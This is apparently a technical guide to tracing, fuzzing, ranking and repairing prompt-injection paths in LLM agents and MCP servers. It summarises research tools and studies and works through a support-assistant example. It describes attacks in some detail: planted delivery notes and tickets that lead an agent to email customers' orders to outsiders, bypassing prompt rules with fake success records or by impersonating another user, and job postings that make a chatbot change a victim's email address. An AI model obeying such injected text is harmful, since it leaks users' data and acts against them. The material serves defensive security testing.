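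For the third claim, Cui reproduced 22 behaviours, in some cases replacing the external effect with a harmless stand-in, and confirmed one vulnerability. Applying the rate of one in 22 to the whole collection would give more than 1,000 vulnerabilities, but that estimate would be worthless because the 22 cases are not a random sample. A panel of five language models helped decide which candidates to inspect first, and Cui included only cases he could reproduce. The cases come from 13 repositories, and the 67 repositories don't represent all agent software either. Even in a random sample of 22, finding one vulnerability would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.1% to 23%.

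### An order for the review

A reviewer can sort the findings by asking four questions about each path:

1. Who can write the source?
2. What authority does the action have?
3. Which guards lie on the path?
4. Must a person approve the action?

For the support assistant, the answers might look like this, with the most urgent path first:

| Path | Who can write the source | What the action can do | Guard | Approval |
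|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket to `run_report` | Any customer | Read whatever the database account can read | None | None |
| Delivery note to `send_email` | Any customer | Send any text to any address | None | None |
| Help page to `send_email` | Staff | Send any text to any address | None | None |
| Staff request to a refund tool | Staff | Pay out money | The order must belong to the customer | A manager |
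| Ticket to `ticket.category` | Any customer | Send a ticket to the wrong team | None | None |

The answer to the first question gives a rough order, and the answers to the others can move a path up or down. For example, any customer can influence the category, but the action is so weak that the path belongs at the bottom. The help-page path would move up if customers could comment on those pages.

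A guard in code is much stronger protection than an instruction in a prompt. In *Make Agent Defeat Agent*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) confirmed 34 vulnerabilities with AgentFuzz, the tool that attacks running agents with generated prompts. In 14 of these cases, they first got past the model's refusals or rules that the developers had written into the prompt. One of the tested agents, TaskWeaver, relied on a prompt that told its planner to reject risky requests. A reviewer should therefore treat a path protected only by such a rule as nearly unguarded.

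An approval step helps only if the person can recognise a harmful action. Aider, a coding assistant, asks its user before it fetches a web address. *AGENTLENS* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a project file that presents an address inside the hosting company's network as a page of documentation. The user confirms the request, and nothing in the code checks where the address leads. If the shop's manager sees only the subject lines of the emails they approve, the approval should not lower the path's rank.

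AgentLens, the tool that Lv and colleagues built, can calculate the order automatically:

```
priority = 0.7 × severity − 0.3 × length
```

Severity is the sum of the scores of all weaknesses on the path, and length is the number of components the path passes through. AgentLens divides each by the largest value among the paths. Because severity is a sum, a path with several moderate weaknesses can outrank a path with one serious weakness. The formula also doesn't account for who can write to the source. The researchers tested every path that remained after removing duplicates, so their results don't show whether the ranking helps. Such a score is a reasonable way to order paths that have the same answers to the four questions.

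Low-ranked findings should stay on the list, since the automatic pruning that He and colleagues tested also removed real paths.

### Directed fuzzing with AgentFuzz

*Fuzzing* means running a program on many generated inputs and watching what happens. *Directed* fuzzing aims these inputs at chosen lines of code, in this case the sinks. An ordinary fuzzer changes individual bytes, which is of little use when the input is a request in plain language. AgentFuzz works with whole sentences:

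1. Find each call to a known sink and follow its callers backwards as far as the code allows.
2. Ask a language model to write a request that should make the agent use this code, based on the names of the classes and methods in the chain. This request is called a *seed*.
3. Run the agent on the request, record which functions it executes and give the request a score.
4. Choose the request with the highest score, change it and run the agent again.
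5. When a request reaches the sink, add a harmless test value and check whether it arrives there.

For `run_report`, the first seed might be "Show me last month's sales by product." The backward search may stop at `run_report` because no line of the program calls it by name. AgentFuzz can continue without this call edge because the agent chooses the tool at run time.

The score combines three parts:

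```
score = 0.5 × S + 0.5 × (1 / d) − penalty
```

`S` is a language model's rating, from 0 to 10, of how closely the executed functions match the purpose of the target. `d` is the shortest known distance in the code from an executed function to the sink. If no route is known, AgentFuzz treats the distance as infinite, which makes the distance term zero. The penalty grows each time AgentFuzz chooses the same request or another request for the same chain, which keeps the search from getting stuck.

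With these weights, the rating can add five points, while a distance of one step adds only half a point, so the search depends largely on the language model's judgement. This seems justified, because when the researchers removed the rating and kept the distance, AgentFuzz found 27 vulnerabilities instead of 34, barely more than the 26 it found by choosing requests at random.

AgentFuzz has two ways to change a request. If the agent used the wrong tool, a language model rewrites the request to describe the intended task more clearly. If the agent used the right tool but a condition in the code stopped it, AgentFuzz uses a constraint solver to find a value that satisfies the condition. For example, if `run_report` accepts only queries for a table named `sales`, the solver finds that the argument must contain `sales`. AgentFuzz then looks for the part of the request that the model copied into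 the argument and replaces that part with the solver's value.

AgentFuzz tests whether an attack succeeded by intercepting the sinks while the agent runs and looking for the test value in the parsed argument, so it doesn't rely on the agent's own account of what it did. However, a harmless value that reaches the sink doesn't prove that a harmful one would. The researchers repeated each attack by hand on their own server with harmful values. All 34 attacks worked, although five required a sandbox escape.

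### Results on 20 applications

The test covered 20 open-source agents that offer a web service, each with at least 1,000 GitHub stars. AgentFuzz found 828 calls to sinks and confirmed vulnerabilities in 14 of the agents. It had five minutes per call, which adds up to the reported 69 hours, or about two hours per vulnerability. The language model cost at most $6.90 per agent.

LLMSmith, the backward search for code execution, found 10 of the same vulnerabilities and raised 332 false alarms, for a precision of 2.9%. Its developers had reported at most 13.7% false positives on agent frameworks. In the applications, many of the sinks it reported received values that no user could control, and some had effective guards.

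The number of vulnerabilities that AgentFuzz missed is uncertain. Liu, Zhang and colleagues reviewed 83 of the sink calls that it had not reported:

| Result of the review | Calls |
|---|---|
| Users could not control the value | 78 |
| A guard protected the call | 4 |
| A real vulnerability | 1 |

The AgentFuzz paper concludes that the tool misses few vulnerabilities, but there was one miss in its sample of 83 unreported calls. At that rate, AgentFuzz would have missed about ten among all the unreported calls, and its recall would be near 78%. Because the sample is small, the number missed could be anywhere from almost none to about 50. The paper's 97% recall was measured on 35 known vulnerabilities, 34 of which AgentFuzz had found itself.

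The missed vulnerability was in Devika, a coding agent that stores text from one message and passes it to a sink after the next. AgentFuzz can't find such a flaw because it sends a single prompt. Its threat model also covers only attacks by the user, so in the support assistant it could test the path from a ticket to `run_report`, but not the path from a planted delivery note or a saved note. The analyst would also have to add `send_email` to its sinks. ChainFuzzer, from Wu and colleagues, covers both sequences of several tools and content that a tool reads.

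### Testing tools on MCP servers

*VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar search to MCP servers. It looks for three kinds of flaw in a server's tools: command injection, requests to servers the attacker chooses, and access to files outside the permitted folder.

Static analysis first finds paths from a tool's parameters to a dangerous call. An alert may identify only a file and a line, so a second pass finds the function containing that line and matches it to the tool the agent has to choose during testing. The testing stage then generates four differently worded requests for each path and gives them to an agent connected to the server.

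In VIPER-MCP, a language model gives each run two scores from 0 to 10, one for whether the agent chose the right tool and one for how far the test value got. If the agent chose the wrong tool, VIPER-MCP changes the task described in the request. If the value stopped before reaching the dangerous call, VIPER-MCP keeps the task and changes the value. Code added to the server records what reaches that call. In the large scan, a run counted as a confirmed vulnerability only if it also produced a visible effect.

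Sun and colleagues scanned 39,884 repositories and confirmed 106 vulnerabilities, 67 of which had received identifiers in the public CVE catalogue by the time of writing. They also compared VIPER-MCP with two existing scanners on 130 vulnerable and 130 harmless servers:

| Tool | Vulnerable servers found | False alarms on harmless servers |
|---|---|---|
| MCPSafetyScanner | 47 of 130 | 56 of 130 |
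| Cisco's MCP Scanner | 35 of 130 | 32 of 130 |
| VIPER-MCP | 120 of 130 | 0 of 130 |

The comparison favours VIPER-MCP, since 67 of the 130 vulnerable servers were included only because it had already found them. The researchers attribute its 10 misses to kinds of flaw that it doesn't cover, such as SQL injection, so all 10 were probably among the other 63 servers. If so, it found 53 of those 63, or 84%. This is still a good result, but the miss rate of 16% is about twice the reported 7.7%.

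The scan also leaves out tools that are powerful by design. If a tool exists to run shell commands, Sun and colleagues do not count running a command as a vulnerability. By the same reasoning, `run_report` would not count, because its purpose is to run SQL that the model writes, even though that path is the most urgent one for the shop. A clean result therefore means only that the test found no unintended flaw in the tools, which may still be unsafe to give to an agent.

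The case studies also show that an agent may change a suspicious value before passing it to a tool. In one run, the agent replaced an odd project number in a web address with an ordinary one. In another, it escaped punctuation that would have changed the meaning of a command. The code had no guard in either case, and later attempts succeeded. A tester who saw only the first attempt might have attributed the protection to the code rather than the model.

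### Auditing along a graph with AgentLens

AgentLens covers a wider range of flaws. It builds a graph of the agent's components and the calls and data that connect them, then annotates the graph with weaknesses and guardrails. It finds the weaknesses in public vulnerability reports and by having a language model search the code, and it takes the guardrails from the agent's prompts, settings, permission checks and approval steps.

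AgentLens follows the graph from places where outside text enters to security-critical operations. It removes paths contained in longer ones and keeps one path from each group with the same start, end and weaknesses. For each remaining path, a language model writes a test input that takes the guardrails into account. The model then places the input in a conversation of up to five turns, so AgentLens can test actions that an agent takes only during a longer task. The researchers defined the condition for a violation before each test, and security experts reviewed the results.

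The test used five coding agents:

| Agent | Components with a possible weakness | Paths tested | Vulnerabilities confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aider | 60 | 19 | 8 |
| MetaGPT | 83 | 12 | 6 |
| Goose | 303 | 12 | 12 |
| Cline | 58 | 16 | 8 |
| Roo-Code | 31 | 11 | 10 |
| Total | 535 | 70 | 44 |

Auditing an agent took 40 minutes on average. Goose had five times as many suspect components as Aider but fewer paths to test, so the number of suspect components is a poor predictor of the amount of work. About 63% of the paths led to a confirmed vulnerability, a high rate for a security scan.

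Not all of the 44 are injection paths as defined here. The 12 with public CVE identifiers include a login code sent without encryption, which involves no injected text. In other cases, planted project guidelines led the agent to write insecure SQL code, which does harm only if someone later uses it. The other 32 are not public, so an outside reader can't yet sort them.

Lv and colleagues also compared AgentLens with AgentFuzz and the static scanner Agent Audit:

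| Agent | AgentLens | AgentFuzz | Agent Audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langflow | 11 | 3 | 0 |
| Aider | 8 | 0 | 3 |

AgentLens looks for more kinds of flaw and uses several turns, so the table doesn't show how much the graph itself helps. A test on OpenClaw provides stronger evidence for the whole method. AgentLens found 15 of 20 known vulnerabilities, while Claude Opus 4.6, the language model it uses, made three attempts on its own and found none in one and two in each of the others. The model may have read about these vulnerabilities during training, but its poor results without AgentLens suggest that memory doesn't explain the difference.

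Lv and colleagues repeated the Aider test five times with the same graph and confirmed seven or eight vulnerabilities each time. The mean was 7.2, so four runs found seven and one found eight. The main table lists eight for Aider, which is the top of this range. They report only the counts, so the runs may not have found the same vulnerabilities. A team that needs a complete list should combine the findings from several runs.

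### How many attempts are enough

If an attack works with probability `p` in each attempt, the chance that it fails `n` times in a row is `(1 − p)^n`, provided that the attempts are independent. The chance of seeing it work at least once is therefore:

```
1 − (1 − p)^n
```

For a 95% chance of one success, `n` has to be large enough that `(1 − p)^n` is at most 0.05, which gives:

```
n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)
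```

An attack that works in 5% of attempts needs 2.996 / 0.0513 = 58.4 attempts, or 59 after rounding up.

| Success rate per attempt | Attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it once |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

If all 59 attempts fail, the tester can be 95% confident that the attack's success rate is below about 5%, but not that it is zero. An attacker who sends 100 tickets with an attack that works 1% of the time has a 63% chance of at least one success. A path to a powerful action therefore deserves more test attempts than a path that can only put a ticket in the wrong queue.

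Repeated attempts are often less independent than the formula assumes. If the tester sets the model's *temperature* (the setting that controls randomness) to zero, running the same prompt 59 times may produce nearly the same answer each time. AgentFuzz used a temperature of zero, which makes its results easier to repeat but leaves out variation that real users would see.

The wording of an attack also matters. Suppose that half of all wordings work in 10% of attempts and the other half never work, so the average rate is 5%. A tester who repeats one randomly chosen wording 59 times has only about a 50% chance of seeing the attack succeed, because that wording may never work. Using a new wording for each attempt raises the chance to 95%.

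*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) measured this effect on a small model with 1.5 billion parameters. One family of attack wordings succeeded about half the time and another only 4% of the time. At a success rate near one half, ten independent attempts would have at least a 99.8% chance of including a success, but resending the same prompt ten times lowered that chance to 93.6%. The effect may differ in larger models, but a tester can guard against it with little effort by varying the wording, the surrounding task and the other text in the prompt, and by using the same temperature as the deployed application.

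Real attackers also learn from their failures. In *LLMail-Inject* (2025), a contest in which teams attacked a simulated email assistant, the teams that succeeded needed an average of 89 submissions before their first success against one detection method and 506 against another, though the numbers varied greatly between teams. Even so, a patient attacker could easily exploit a path that withstood 59 attempts.

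### What a failed attempt shows

The log of a failed attempt usually contains the reason for the failure, and only one of the common reasons is evidence of a guard in the code:

| What happened | What the tester learned | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose another tool or just answered | This request does not lead to the action | Change the task in the request |
| The model refused | This model refused this wording | Try other wordings |
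| The model changed the value | The value did not reach the code intact | Test the code separately |
| The code rejected the call | A guard stopped this value | Compare the guard with everything the sink accepts |
| The service failed or a file was missing | Nothing about the path | Repeat the attempt |

The reasons for a failed run are easy to confuse. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (Erdem, 2026), four models each attacked the same test server 100 times. An early draft counted some failed runs as safety refusals, but the full logs showed that the connection to the model had failed. The models completed the attack in 25, 56, 61 and 85 of their 100 runs, although the prompt and the target never changed. This variation also affects any other test in which a language model writes the attacks, so an attack that fails once may succeed on another run against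 the same target.

A tester can check the code without relying on the application's model at all. The following test replaces the model with a fixed reply and the mail server with a list:

```python
replies = iter([tool_call("send_email", recipient="outsider@example.com",
                          subject="Test", body="Harmless test text"),
                final_answer("Done")])
sent = []
llm.choose_tool = lambda messages, tools: next(replies)
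mail_server.send = lambda *email: sent.append(email)
handle_ticket(ordinary_ticket)
```

If `sent` contains the email afterwards, no code between the model's output and the mail server stopped it, so one run is enough to confirm the second half of the path. Testing the first half, whether a ticket or a help page can make the model produce such a call, still requires repeated attempts with the real model.

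The result of the fixed-reply test remains valid until someone changes the code or its settings, but the result for the real model can change with a new model version, even if the shop hasn't touched the program.

*BrowseSafe++* (2026) shows how little an old attack reveals about a new model. Its test gave seven agents 1,024 tasks with injected instructions, then allowed up to 64 attempts per task in which the attacker could revise the injection:

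| Model | Original injection succeeded | Succeeded after revision |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6% | 78.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% | 92.9% |

A team that replayed only the original injections would have rated GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 as the safest of these four. Against revised injections, Claude Sonnet 5 was much harder to attack than either. Success also depended on the attack's goal. Attacks that tried to change something in the application succeeded on 7.9% of tasks against Claude Sonnet 5, compared with 40.6% for attacks that only tried to change its answer. A test that measures only misleading answers could therefore overstate the risk to `send_email`, though the difference varied by model.

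The model that writes the attacks also affects the results. When Sun and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 for this, VIPER-MCP found at most two of the 130 vulnerable servers, because the model refused to write the tests. With GPT-5.4 mini, it found between 83 and 88. A scan that reports no vulnerabilities should therefore include the number of test inputs that reached the agent and the versions of both models.

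## Cutting the path and checking the repair

Suppose that tests confirm the worst path in the support assistant, in which a customer's ticket makes it read other people's orders and email them to an outsider. The shop can intervene at several points between the ticket and the email:

| Point on the path | Repair | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Move the ticket and help pages out of the developer's instructions | Persuade the model from a user message or tool result |
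| Model's output | Accept only values from a fixed list | Make the model pick the wrong value |
| Arguments | Check them against the logged-in customer's rights | Anything the check allows |
| Authority | Give the tool a weaker database account | Anything the account allows |
| Execution | Run generated code in a sandbox | Use whatever the sandbox can reach |
| Approval | Ask a person before sending | Mislead that person |
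| Tool set | Stop offering `run_report` and `send_email` together | Do harm with one tool, or through the final answer |

The first repair works only if the model behaves as intended. David C calls a model an "inherently confusable deputy", a component that outsiders may always be able to trick into misusing its authority. He therefore recommends focusing on safeguards that don't depend on a model.

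### Repairs in the support assistant

Moving untrusted text into user messages takes little work and may stop some attacks, so the shop should still do it. Tool descriptions should be fixed text. In GitHub's example, a lookup tool needs a topic from the user. The tool's description lists the permitted topics, its parameter accepts only those topics, and its code checks the topic again before using it. The check in the code is the most important because it works whatever the model returns.

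The shop can repair `run_report` in the same way:

```python
REPORTS = {
    "my_orders": "SELECT id, status FROM orders WHERE customer_id = ?",
    "my_refunds": "SELECT id, amount FROM refunds WHERE customer_id = ?"}

def run_report(name, session):
    if name not in REPORTS:
        raise ValueError("unknown report")
    return cursor.execute(REPORTS[name], [session.user.id]).fetchall()
```

The model now supplies only the name of a report. The dispatcher has to add `session` itself and reject any tool call that includes one. An attacker can still make the model choose the wrong report, but both reports contain only the current customer's data. However, the assistant can no longer answer questions the shop didn't anticipate.

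`send_email` can also take its recipient from the session, which stops a poisoned help page from causing a customer's order to be emailed to an outsider. The shop still needs both repairs, because when the attacker is the customer, the email goes to the attacker anyway. Removing `send_email` wouldn't close this gap either, because the customer reads the assistant's final answer, and the original `run_report` could leak data through it.

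These checks belong inside the tools, where every caller has to pass them. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) identifies insufficient validation of data at tool interfaces as a root cause of both prompt injection and ordinary flaws in MCP servers.

David C relays the rule that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An assistant that reads a customer's ticket could then see only that customer's orders. If strangers can comment on the help pages, the assistant would have almost no privileges after reading a help page. Run-time trust labels can enforce a similar rule, with a similar loss of privileges.

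A sandbox suits programs such as Vanna.AI that have to execute generated code, but it should block unnecessary network access and contain no valuable credentials. It would not protect the original `run_report`, because the SQL runs in the database.

An approval step should show the complete call, including the recipient and body of an email, and the application should execute exactly what the person approved. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026) recommends letting users review generated SQL in critical applications such as finance. The reviewer must be able to read SQL and must not be the attacker, which rules out the shop's customers.

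### What parameterised queries can still do

Parameters still protect the values in a fixed query, such as the customer's number in the repaired `run_report`. In the original version, the model writes the query itself. Even if it wrote `SELECT * FROM customers WHERE id = ?` and supplied the number separately, it would still have chosen the table. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* lists parameterised queries, read-only execution and output validation as countermeasures. Parameterised queries help when the model only fills in values, but a program that needs free-form SQL has to rely on the other two.

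Parameters also don't check anyone's rights. `lookup_order` can pass an order number to the database as a parameter and still return another customer's order.

### Defences in the prompt-to-SQL study

Pedro, Carreira and colleagues (2023), in *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks*, tested defences for free-form SQL. They built a job-listing site with a LangChain chatbot whose database account could run any statement on any table. Their seven attacks fall into three classes:

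- **Unrestricted prompt.** The prompt sets no security limits, so a simple request is enough to delete a table, change a record or read all the users' details.
- **Direct attacks on a restricted prompt.** The prompt forbids changes to the database or access to other users' data. The researchers got around the first rule by including a fake record of the command succeeding, and around the second by claiming to be the other user.
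- **Indirect attacks on a restricted prompt.** The attacker plants text in a job posting. In one attack, the chatbot tells other users that there are no jobs. In the other, it changes a victim's email address and then answers the original question as if nothing had happened.

The researchers ran each attack 30 times on GPT-3.5. All the attacks worked every time, except that the false answer succeeded in only 60% of runs on the chatbot version that can make several queries. Changing the email address was possible only with that version.

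They then added a chatbot to an existing bookstore application and tried four defences. The first was a database role that could only read. The second rewrote each query so that it could see only the current user's rows. For user 5, `SELECT email FROM users` becomes:

```sql
SELECT email FROM (
    SELECT * FROM users WHERE user_id = 5
) AS users_alias
```

The third defence put the user's data into the prompt in advance, so the chatbot wouldn't need to query for it. The fourth used another model to check query results for injected instructions before the main model read them.

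| Attack | Read-only role | Query rewriting | Preloaded data | Checking model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a table | Stopped | | | |
| Change a record | Stopped | | | |
| Read a whole table | | Stopped | Stopped | |
| Get around a ban on changes | Stopped | | | |
| Get around a ban on reading others' data | | Stopped | Stopped | |
| Plant a false answer | | | | Stopped |
| Plant a change of email address | Stopped | | | Stopped |

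No single defence stopped all seven attacks. The read-only role blocks changes whatever the prompt contains, but it still allows the chatbot to read other people's data. Rewriting limits what the chatbot can read if the developer lists every sensitive table and the parser finds every reference to those tables. Preloading becomes expensive with large amounts of data and offers little protection if the chatbot can still query the same tables.

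Pedro and colleagues describe the checking model as a partial defence because the text it inspects can also manipulate it. The model was the slowest of the four defences, adding about 0.4 seconds per check, compared with less than 2 milliseconds for rewriting or preloading.

The table records results against these seven attacks, not against an attacker who knows about the defences. The models are also old, but this matters less for database permissions and rewriting, which don't depend on a model. The researchers applied permissions to whole tables and so considered them too coarse, but PostgreSQL, the database they used, can also restrict access to columns and rows. A rule for rows must identify the customer through something that the generated query can't change.

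Later work supports putting the limits in the database. *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control* (Fei and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 21,502 question-and-role pairs covering 53 databases, with an access policy in the prompt. The prompt did not reliably prevent unauthorised queries. Sometimes a model followed the policy in its reasoning and then wrote a query that broke it. The database can block such a query, but the user then gets no answer, even when a permitted query would have answered the question.

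Permission checks also apply to each query separately. *Data Agents Under Attack* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies six systems that analyse databases and warns that individually permitted queries can together reveal private information. For example, someone who may see only totals could request the sales to all customers, then the sales to all but one, and subtract to find the sales to that customer. The paper also warns that a valid, read-only query can use enough computing resources to make the database unavailable to others.

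*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes another design, an SQL agent in which the model writes a query and analysis code but never reads the results, so text planted in the database can't influence it. But the model also can't check whether the results answer the question, or correct the query if they don't. The user's request can still inject instructions.

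### Rewriting the descriptions of MCP tools

A team that uses someone else's MCP server may be unable to change its code. Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, tried to make the model less likely to trigger such a server's flaws. Their system, SpellSmith, has three steps:

1. Use the tool's name, description and parameters to estimate which sensitive operation it performs and which parameters could carry hostile input.
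2. Add this information to the tool's description, along with the likely types of flaw and rules for refusing a call.
3. Before each call, ask the model to reconsider the user's request, the chosen tool and the arguments.

The researchers tested SpellSmith on GPT-4o with 792 malicious prompts for 130 tools on 45 servers. They based the prompts on real vulnerabilities, mostly command injection and file access outside the permitted folder. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded:

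| Tool description | Without the third step | With the third step |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.61% | 2.19% |
| General warning | 21.63% | 0.67% |
| Warning about the wrong type of flaw | 9.89% | 0.17% |
| SpellSmith's warning | 6.69% | 0.04% |

With the complete system, only one of the 792 prompts ever succeeded. The third step alone did more than the new descriptions. A warning about the wrong type of flaw worked nearly as well as SpellSmith's, so much of the benefit probably comes from making the model more cautious rather than from identifying the flaw correctly.

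SpellSmith is useful as a temporary measure because code repairs are slow and sometimes incomplete. Shi and colleagues found that repairs to MCP servers took an average of 37 days and changed about 204 lines. Four of the 41 repairs they examined left the flaw exploitable. In the Markdownify server, for example, a developer added a filter to keep a tool from fetching pages on private networks, but a user pointed out that attackers could bypass it.

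But new descriptions leave the vulnerable code in place. A client that loads the original description can still trigger the flaw, and so can a program that calls the tool without a model. The prompts used ten known jailbreak strategies, which is a weaker test than using attacks adapted to the new descriptions. All the prompts were malicious, so the test doesn't measure how often the model would refuse a legitimate call. A team can add the descriptions while it waits for a repair and keep them afterwards, but it should treat the path as open until someone fixes the code or restricts the tool's authority.

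### Checking that the repair works

After a repair, the analyst should run the same trace again. If the developers removed a tool, the path to it should be gone. If they added a check, the path should still exist but pass through the check. An alert can also disappear while the flaw remains, for example when a developer moves the database call into a helper that the scanner doesn't follow. A scanner that doesn't recognise a sound check will keep reporting the path even though the flaw is fixed.

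The next step is to test the repaired code with fixed model outputs. A refusal by the live model proves little about the code, as the OpenClaw repairs showed. These tests cover both sides of the new `run_report`:

```python
for name in ["SELECT * FROM customers", "my_orders; DROP TABLE orders"]:
    with pytest.raises(ValueError):
        run_report(name, alice_session)

assert run_report("my_orders", alice_session) == ALICES_ORDERS
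```

Testing both the attack and the program's normal functions matters because a repair can block the attack by breaking the feature. In *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026), Ma, Rong and colleagues had 20 combinations of coding agents and models repair up to 41 real flaws each. A repair had to stop several variants of the attack and keep the program's normal functions working. On average, the combinations repaired about a quarter of the flaws. In 219 of the 571 failed attempts, the normal functions worked but at least one attack still succeeded. In another 120, the repair stopped the attacks but broke a normal function.

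A flaw in LlamaIndex, a framework that ran SQL written by a model, let an attacker create files with SQLite's `ATTACH DATABASE` command. An agent's repair searched the query for dangerous words, which also blocked harmless queries that used "attach" as a name. The developers instead used SQLite's authorizer to deny the attach operation itself while still allowing ordinary reads.

A repair that blocks one injection path can miss another. In ChuanhuChatGPT, a chat interface, HTML from the model could run scripts in a user's browser. An agent's repair escaped the HTML in the usual message-processing code and stopped three attack variants. But that code exited early for messages that already had a certain wrapper, so they reached the browser unescaped. The developers' repair sanitised messages at the point of display, which covered both paths.

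The analyst should therefore search backwards from the action itself. In the support assistant, the search starts at `mail_server.send`, since `send_email` might not be its only caller. The analyst should also look for other ways to cause the same harm. Blocking the email doesn't protect the orders if the final answer can contain them or include an image address that sends them to an outside server when the customer's browser loads the image.

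Once the repair is live, the shop should log the calls it rejects. David C points out that attackers will probably have to refine their attempts, so failed tool calls can be an early warning.

### When to trace again

Some changes can reopen a path or create a new one even if nobody touches the repair:

| Change | What can go wrong | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New tool | It can supply data to existing tools or act on their results | Inventory, call graph and tool combinations |
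| New model | It may follow instructions that the old one ignored | Attacks on the live model |
| New framework version | It may call tools differently or change a default setting | Call graph and tests of the guards |
| New data source | Someone new can write into the prompt | Inventory and paths from the new source |
| New permission | An existing path can do more damage | Ranking of the paths and tests of the action |

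Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, show why an application needs to be tested with new attacks when its model changes. They built a web application that an attacker could trick into sending requests from its own server, and tried five attack scenarios with seven models. Some models were substantially more susceptible than others, although the flaw was in the application.

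MCP servers need regular checks because their operators can change them without notice. *MCPThreatHive* (2026) warns that the protocol has no version pinning for tool descriptions, so a server that passed an audit may behave differently later. A client can save the reviewed descriptions and stop if they change, but this won't detect new code behind an old description. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) recommends that developers update code and descriptions together, and that clients not trust descriptions by default. For a local server, the team can also pin the code version and trace the code again before each upgrade. It can't do this for a server that someone else runs, so limiting the data and credentials that server can access is safer.
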